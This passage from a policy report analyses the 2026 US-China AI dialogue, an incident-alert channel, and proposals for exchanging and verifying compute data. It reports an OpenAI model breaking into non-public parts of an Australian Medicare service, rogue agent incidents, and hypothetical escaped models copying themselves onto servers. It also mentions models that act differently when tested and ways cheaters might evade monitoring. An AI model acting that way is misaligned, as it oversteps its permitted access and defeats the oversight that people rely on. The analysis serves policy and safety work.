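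The two texts match much more closely than the Woodside or Geneva readouts did. Both describe the dialogue's purpose and the incident channel in nearly the same words, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. However, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American version. The word "next" also implies an earlier exchange, presumably the one in New York.

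The other difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the forum appears on the Chinese list as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the Chinese had adopted SI, it could have counted as a very small piece of shared vocabulary, the second step on the scale.

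Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who took the word literally could argue that an ordinary chatbot's failure was outside the channel's scope. Nobody in either government appears to intend this narrow reading. The White House seems to use SI for everything others call AI.

The texts contain no figures on compute and no promise to exchange any, and they do not mention chips, data centers or training runs. Two days later, China's Foreign Ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The statement is warmer than anything the ministry had published about Geneva but adds no commitment.

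Trump was not seeking new obligations either. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration had also criticised AI developers for proposals it called "globalist governance". A line for reporting accidents fitted this position fairly well, because no American company would have to change how it built its models.

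The Chinese list also includes a military item that received less attention, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The item does not mention AI, but if an AI system interfered with a warship or a satellite, the officers using that arrangement might well hear about it before the diplomats did.

### Bessent's speech on testing

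Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the United States expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

This was the American agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing or human control as subjects for the dialogue. But Chinese experts such as Xiao and Cai had asked for exchanges on testing, so Beijing may have had no objection.

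The United States and China could have a useful exchange about testing without revealing much. Each side could explain which dangers it tests for, how long the tests take and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, while keeping the results private. Some test methods are sensitive too, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains hints on how to attack one. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggested that cooperation could start with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details, but warned that distrust might hinder even that.

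Another problem for the American government is that much of the practice belongs to private companies. The government encourages them to submit models for testing but does not require it, and Al-Sayed finds little independent government testing. Officials would probably need to bring company staff, or at least use company materials, to describe American methods in any detail.

Talks about testing could lead to a discussion of compute. A government that can't test every model needs a rule for choosing which ones to test, such as a compute threshold. If each side explained its rule, they might arrive at a shared threshold and a shared way of counting operations, without either having to name a model above the threshold. These shared definitions would be useful for a declaration. Bessent did not raise this possibility, and an exchange of testing practices on the terms he described would be an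 exchange of views.

### What an incident alert might contain

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying in the same speech that the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". This most naturally means that each government would report trouble caused by its own country's AI. Neither government has published a form for an alert or a sample message.

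A real incident gives some idea of what one might look like. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Now imagine that the service had been Chinese. A useful message from Washington might state:

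- when the model entered, and which system it entered
- that no person had told it to do so
- whether the company had stopped it, and how
- which internet addresses and passwords it had used, so that Chinese engineers could look for traces
- whom to call with questions

None of this requires disclosing how many chips were used to train the model. Chinese officials would want to know what the model had done to their system and whether it might do it again, and the number of chips would not change either answer. The message would fit on one page and might prevent a great deal of trouble.

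Some alerts would incidentally reveal a little about compute. If one government sent an alert about a model in training, the other might learn of a training run it hadn't known about. An escaped model could require more disclosure. If it had copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, investigators would need to know where it was running and roughly how much computing power it had. Even then, the information would concern one emergency, and the country could keep the rest of its clusters secret.

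### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model

Al-Sayed examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, as a precedent for the channel. They are a closer precedent than the Cold War hotline, which people often cite. The American and Russian centers can exchange secure messages at any hour, mostly short, fixed-format notices required by arms control agreements. She thinks a similar format could force governments to work out procedures for AI that they have not yet considered.

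The effort may be worthwhile because an AI agent that escaped from a poorly secured laboratory could damage another country's infrastructure or disrupt a network that also carries military communications. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A government that knew within an hour that the attack was an accident would be much less likely to make a catastrophic decision.

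The nuclear centers have an advantage that an AI channel would lack, because a government knows when it moves or tests a missile. When an AI model breaks into something, the company behind it may be the only one to know. Australia's government did not hear about the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). However fast a channel to Beijing is, Washington can't use it to report an incident it doesn't know about. Al-Sayed concludes that the nuclear-center model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

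The comparison also shows how a communication line could eventually carry more sensitive information. The nuclear centers send data because treaties specify what each side must report. If the two governments ever agreed to exchange lists of clusters, officials could send them through an AI channel that already had staff and a secure connection. But having the channel would not make the agreement any easier to reach, because the hard part is deciding to reveal that information.

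### The missing rules

The governments have not defined a serious incident. If they set a low threshold, American officials could have many incidents to report. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and reporting every such case would mostly give China information it could read in the news. With a high threshold, a warning might arrive only after the damage was obvious.

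It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. In November, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, China's government and the model's developer may both be unaware of the attack. On a literal reading of Bessent's wording, Beijing should send an alert, but in practice the Americans would be the ones with information to report.

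Public statements do not identify who would staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it, but an office that deals with tariffs would be an unusual choice to receive urgent messages about a rogue AI at any hour. A cybersecurity agency could judge the technical content but might prefer to keep what it learned secret. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the economic team could each claim the role.

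The governments also haven't explained what should happen after an alert. A country might have to acknowledge the message, answer questions, or let the other side's engineers see the logs. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. An attacker might also send an alert as cover. The experts who met in Thailand in 2024 had faced the same difficulty with "Green-Land" and its faulty weapon.

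Even a well-designed channel would miss some of the most important incidents. Suppose that a government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side will notice an incident and trace it back. Let *M* be the cost of being taken for an attacker, and *A* the cost of admitting the accident. An alert is worthwhile only if

*p* × *M* > *A*

If *M* is ten times *A*, the government should send an alert whenever *p* is above 10%. It would therefore report a model that had broken into a foreign power company, because somebody would probably notice the break-in. If a model had nearly escaped but never left the laboratory, *p* would be close to zero and the government would gain nothing by reporting it. But safety researchers want to hear about such near misses, because they can show what is about to go wrong.

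The September agreement falls short of the fourth step on the disclosure scale, notice of incidents. On 18 November, Al-Sayed said the two governments had yet to make the channel a reality, and neither is publicly known to have sent an alert.

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. He considered this agreement one of the major achievements of the trip.

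Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign, after which thousands of drones could choose targets by themselves. Generals in both countries would find the second version much easier to accept.

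China's account only partly supports him. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or attribute any view on AI to Trump. A Chinese official could truthfully say that Xi endorsed human control over AI and deny that he accepted any rule about weapons.

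After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons within hours. The only public account of the Shenzhen understanding is one cabinet member's recollection on television. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If Bessent's account is accurate, the presidents declared a much broader principle than the one in Lima. It belongs on the third step of the scale, but that placement is less certain than the Lima statement's until China confirms the principle or the White House publishes the wording.

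BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports Trump as saying that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese readout mentions minimum guardrails. The phrase may be another description of the military understanding. If Trump did agree to more than that, he had become a little less reluctant than he was in September, though he had not necessarily accepted any international rules for companies.

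The presidents met three days after the United States announced its new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent defended them in the same interview and said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China could buy. He saw no conflict between competing over AI and keeping humans in military decisions. That is reasonable, because a government can keep humans in those decisions without giving up any chips. Sharing compute data would be harder to separate from the competition, and neither side's account of the meeting suggests that the presidents discussed it.

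### The November round and Miami

It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. Bessent's interview and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen do not mention a round, and no published result is known.

The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the "next exchange". Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and the September texts promised only an exchange of views, which two presidents can have informally. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had called the November event the "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of officials with an agenda. Officials could also have met without announcing it, or the round could have been delayed, as the first session was that summer. The public evidence best fits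 the idea that the governments let the presidents' meeting take the place of the round, but neither government has confirmed this.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reporters have named only trade matters for the agenda: final approval of tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports in each direction, and the future of the tariff truce. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include a date for the AI dialogue or an office to answer the incident line, but the Chinese readout does not mention AI in connection with it.

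## Arguments and proposals for exchanging compute data

The official talks of 2026 led to promises to exchange views and report incidents, but not to any exchange of figures on computing clusters. Researchers have worked out in some detail what such an exchange would require, but they disagree about whether it would make an AI race safer and how early in a dialogue to attempt it.

### Can talking lead to data?

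Two governments can't compare chip counts until they agree on what a cluster is and which number format to use, and experts could settle both questions without revealing any data. Regular talks also let officials meet the people they would need to call about a puzzling figure. Joint technical work may help most, because it gives both sides the same evidence about what a method can detect.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built these ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team looks for ways to cheat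 a proposed method.

The history of test bans also shows how shared science can fail to produce an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not calculations by seismologists, and the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

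Talks can also become a substitute for exchanging compute data. If both governments can announce a glossary and an incident channel, they may feel less pressure to try anything harder. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has run since 2019 and has not publicly proposed such an exchange.

### The monitoring trade-off

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the problem of monitoring. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches and could respond by arming or attacking. The watching state needs a good enough chance of detecting cheating, but it must not learn so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

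Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm within a given period. An agreement is possible only if *τ* can be both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the monitored state safe.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, the monitored state complies when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

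Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, *G* is what the state gains if it succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the other state could offer for complying. A state that tries to arm loses this reward if monitoring detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become obvious.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1, in arbitrary units. Monitoring then has to catch at least 38% of attempts if *λ* is 20%, and at least 71% if *λ* is 30%. Quick cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring. This is a problem for AI agreements, because a company that already runs a large cluster could switch it from answering users' questions to a forbidden training run without building anything.

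Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft, so an agreement would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. Iraq later obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had given up its weapons programs. Saddam Hussein believed, with some reason, that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him.

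The trade-off can sometimes be solved. American negotiators in the 1980s first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

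### A list of cluster locations

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training and give each other a list of every computing site above 10 MW. The list would make intelligence more useful, although it would not expose a hidden site by itself, since a country that cheated would leave that site off. If American agencies notice 60% of hidden clusters in China but, without a list, can prove a violation at only half of them, then *τ* is 30%. With a list, any large unlisted cluster is a violation, so *τ* rises to 60%. In the example above, that is enough to deter cheating when *λ* is 20%, but not when it is 30%.

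A country that hands over the list shows its rival where to aim missiles, hackers or recruiters. Baker and colleagues accept that a rival could use declarations to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. They argue that deterrence and physical protection could reduce it. However, deterrence works less well against sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

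Disclosing the locations of the largest sites adds little risk, since a rival with satellites can probably find them anyway. Other secrets at those sites may matter more. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be safer at civilian facilities than at military bases, which favours monitoring AI because companies own most clusters. But Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector checking the chips could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

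China would probably find a list of large sites easier to accept than a chip count, because a count could expose its chip shortage, much as inspections could have exposed Britain's empty stores. A list of sites would reveal less about the shortage, but it would also be less useful to the United States. The reverse is true of missiles, whose locations are more dangerous to reveal than their total.

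One way to ease the trade-off is to give the lists to a neutral body that reports only violations. Both countries would have to trust it, and Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Encryption might reduce the need for trust. A simple version could work like this:

1. Each government encrypts every entry on its list with a separate key and gives the other government the encrypted list. The recipient learns only how many entries there are.
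2. If the recipient later finds a suspicious building, it asks whether the building is on the list.
3. The owner hands over the key for that one entry. The recipient decrypts it and sees that the owner had declared the site from the start.
4. If the owner can't produce a working key, the recipient asks for an inspection.

The owner would reveal only sites that its rival had already found. But the rival might ask about many innocent buildings to learn what each one was, so the two governments would need to limit the number of questions.

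### What unofficial experts can safely discuss

Experts could work on such a scheme without using any real addresses. Guest and Williams wrote their 2024 brief on unofficial talks to identify subjects like this, which are useful to discuss and unlikely to lead anyone to reveal sensitive information.

The first risk is proliferation, in which participants help a rival build more dangerous systems. This can happen even in a conversation about safety, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which participants reveal how advanced their country's AI is against their government's wishes. For example, if someone mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous skill, others may infer that the models are close to having it.

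Guest and Williams consider many subjects fairly safe:

- how developers assess models before release, and what each country has learned from regulating AI
- which risks need international rules or institutions, and which red lines nobody should cross
- how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries
- published research on how AI accidents might happen
- some technical safety methods, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally

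They are more careful about testing. They would share methods for testing whether a model can escape human control, but not methods for testing whether it can help build a weapon, because testers often have to draw out a dangerous ability before they can measure it.

The brief does not list compute among its topics, but its reasoning suggests that experts could safely discuss how to define a cluster, lay out a register or design an agency to hold the register, as long as they used invented or public examples. An engineer who mentioned an employer's unpublished chip count over dinner would be unintentionally disclosing a capability. The brief leaves governments to decide whether to disclose such numbers deliberately.

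Even discussing definitions could reveal some information. If an American delegate insisted that a register start at 50,000 chips instead of 5,000, the Chinese delegates might guess that the United States had something to hide between those sizes.

### Why two models of a race disagree

Guest and Williams also consider whether knowing more about a rival's AI makes a race more dangerous, citing two formal models with different results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that more information increases the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that it does so only when "decisiveness" is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

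In the older model, each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's technology then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Take two teams whose abilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, and assume that each team would hate losing as much as a disaster. The equilibrium then depends on what the teams know:

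| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own ability | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

When both teams' abilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1 it chooses *s* = 0.1, because if it chose more, its rival could overtake it by choosing less. The chance of disaster is then 90%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The 42% is the average over all possible leads. Teams that don't know either team's ability can't tell when a race is close, so they have less reason to take risks.

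This result relies on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck play a larger part. A common formula for contests, used here only as an illustration, gives a team with performance *a* the following chance of beating a team with performance *b*:

*a*^*n* / (*a*^*n* + *b*^*n*)

The exponent *n* measures decisiveness. If two teams are evenly matched and one cuts corners on safety to improve its performance by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when *n* is 1, and to 87% when *n* is 20. News that the race is close is therefore much more dangerous in the second case.

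The two models conflict less than they seem to, because the older one describes an extremely decisive race. Which model fits AI depends on whether a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance, and nobody knows whether it would. Guest and Williams also warn that both models assume that AI developers are coherent actors who maximise their expected benefit, which may not be true of a company, let alone a country.

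Neither model deals specifically with chips. In the older model, a large known lead is reassuring, and an exchange of chip counts would probably show a large American lead. But Chinese AI models perform much closer to American ones than one would expect from the hardware. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best of them only about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October 2026. Chip data could therefore make American developers feel safer than they should, or prompt them to ask what else explains the narrow gap.

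Daley reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He thinks both countries could benefit from warning each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the leading country would have no reason to give such warnings.

### What anyone could check, and how soon

Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of ownership, which cover who has large clusters and where, from declarations of use, which cover what the clusters are doing. They consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive. Under their proposal, a declaration of use would include the model's weights, training data and code, which inspectors would examine with technology that keeps them confidential.

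Some methods work from outside a country, but most need its cooperation. The table is based on their assessment.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cooperation needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Large sites | No | Little |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | No | Little |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Anything that staff know | Yes, for regular access to staff | Little |
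| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Chips missing from declared sites | Yes | Hardest for chips already sold |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Yes | Possibly millions of devices, and unsolved problems of analysis |
| Taps on the network between chips | What the chips were running | Yes | New hardware for the strongest versions |
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed record of use | Yes | Possibly new chips |

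If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching false statements about known clusters but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a party that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check by building a hidden cluster. The whole system is then only about 20% effective.

The technical methods could, for example, use power meters to detect undeclared work. An operator would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat random parts of them on computers they trust to check the results. They would then compare the electricity the declared work should have used with the meter reading. If a 10 MW site uses 240 megawatt-hours in a day and the declared work explains only 190, the remaining 50 could have powered about 2,000 of the site's 10,000 H100s. But if the estimate can be off by 5%, about 500 chips could do undeclared work without being detected.

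Methods that rely on people are simpler, and they work better when a secret needs many people to keep it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

The figure is only 18% for a hand-picked team of 20. Baker and colleagues warn that automation will reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, and therefore the number of potential whistleblowers.

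Preparation could take from months to many years. Scher and Thiergart thought a national chip registry was feasible within a year, and two governments with registries could exchange entries soon after deciding to. Sensors would take longer. The world has about 20 million AI chips, so one sensor per chip would require a huge manufacturing effort, while one per rack of 70 chips would require roughly 290,000 sensors and give less precise readings. Security features inside chips could take longest, because attackers have often broken them and a manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

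*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin School, examines several possible agreements and how states might verify them. According to IAPS, a think tank with two contributors on the team, the report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If so, the tools would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

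Daley is less confident. The AI that helps an inspector spot a forbidden training run can also help a spy work out a laboratory's schedule from the same readings. A rival could also store the readings and analyse them years later with better software. A government that fears this will release less data. The other side will then be less sure that the government is complying and will demand more access, which makes the fear worse.

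Daley wants to slow this cycle with monitoring methods that separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined intelligence agency.

### What should come first

Most experts who advise on the US–China dialogue would start with much more modest exchanges than compute data. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges, for instance on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial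 Intelligence Governance* also recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues, but does not propose declarations of compute.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most modest agenda. They want technical experts from both governments to meet often and share best practices, without bargaining. They reject Chris McGuire's goal of agreements that would constrain both countries' AI, and they consider even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase. Each country would adopt safety measures because it found them useful, whether or not the other did the same.

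Under this approach, a government has little reason to share sensitive compute data, because it can't ask for anything in return. The dialogue could go well for ten years without ever covering the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander could fairly reply that compute data was never their goal, and that better testing would make AI safer without it. Two governments that can't yet run an incident line are also unlikely to manage a shared register. Voluntary publication would still fit MacCarthy and Schonander's rules. China already publishes a national total for computing power, and the United States could publish one too without negotiating.

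Proposals that ask for declarations come mainly from researchers who study verification. Daley's, the most specific, would require the United States and China to announce in advance any training run above an agreed size, and would make undeclared runs of that size illegal. AI companies and data centers would keep records that are hard to alter, and a jointly run office would compare them with lists of chips. If the records and lists did not match, the office could ask for access. Daley offers this as a demanding test case, not as a plan that the governments could adopt now.

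James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He said that the two countries saw the risks differently and that negotiators lacked the necessary data. The objection about data is partly circular, since an exchange is one way to get the data, and the first SALT talks went ahead with American figures alone. The objection about differing views of the risks is harder to answer, and Daley concedes that verification can't create a shared interest where none exists.

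Timing is another weakness of training declarations. If the joint office discovers an illegal run only after the company has finished and copied the model, the other country gets no useful warning. Daley therefore proposes monitoring runs while they are under way and agreeing on penalties beforehand. He also expects the limits to need regular revision, because developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing time to reason, without a new training run.

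Chinese support for declarations is difficult to judge. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong, whose proposals came closest to what the governments agreed in 2026, asked for exchanges on incidents and testing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. It found moderate overlap on licensing and registration, but only weak overlap on information disclosure and "input controls", which presumably include rules on chips. Chinese officials might therefore find a domestic register more familiar than a duty to share it. The overlap may have shrunk since, because the American documents included Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked.

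Joint tests of monitoring methods could appeal to both camps. They count as technical exchange, so they fit a modest dialogue, and the governments would learn from them whether a later declaration was worth having. Daley recommends trials of this kind, as do Baker and colleagues. An obvious objection is that a test that finds a way to cheat also teaches people how to cheat. Daley would let a panel that both governments trust keep the methods secret and publish only its conclusions and how certain it is of them. The two governments would first have to agree on who sits on the panel.
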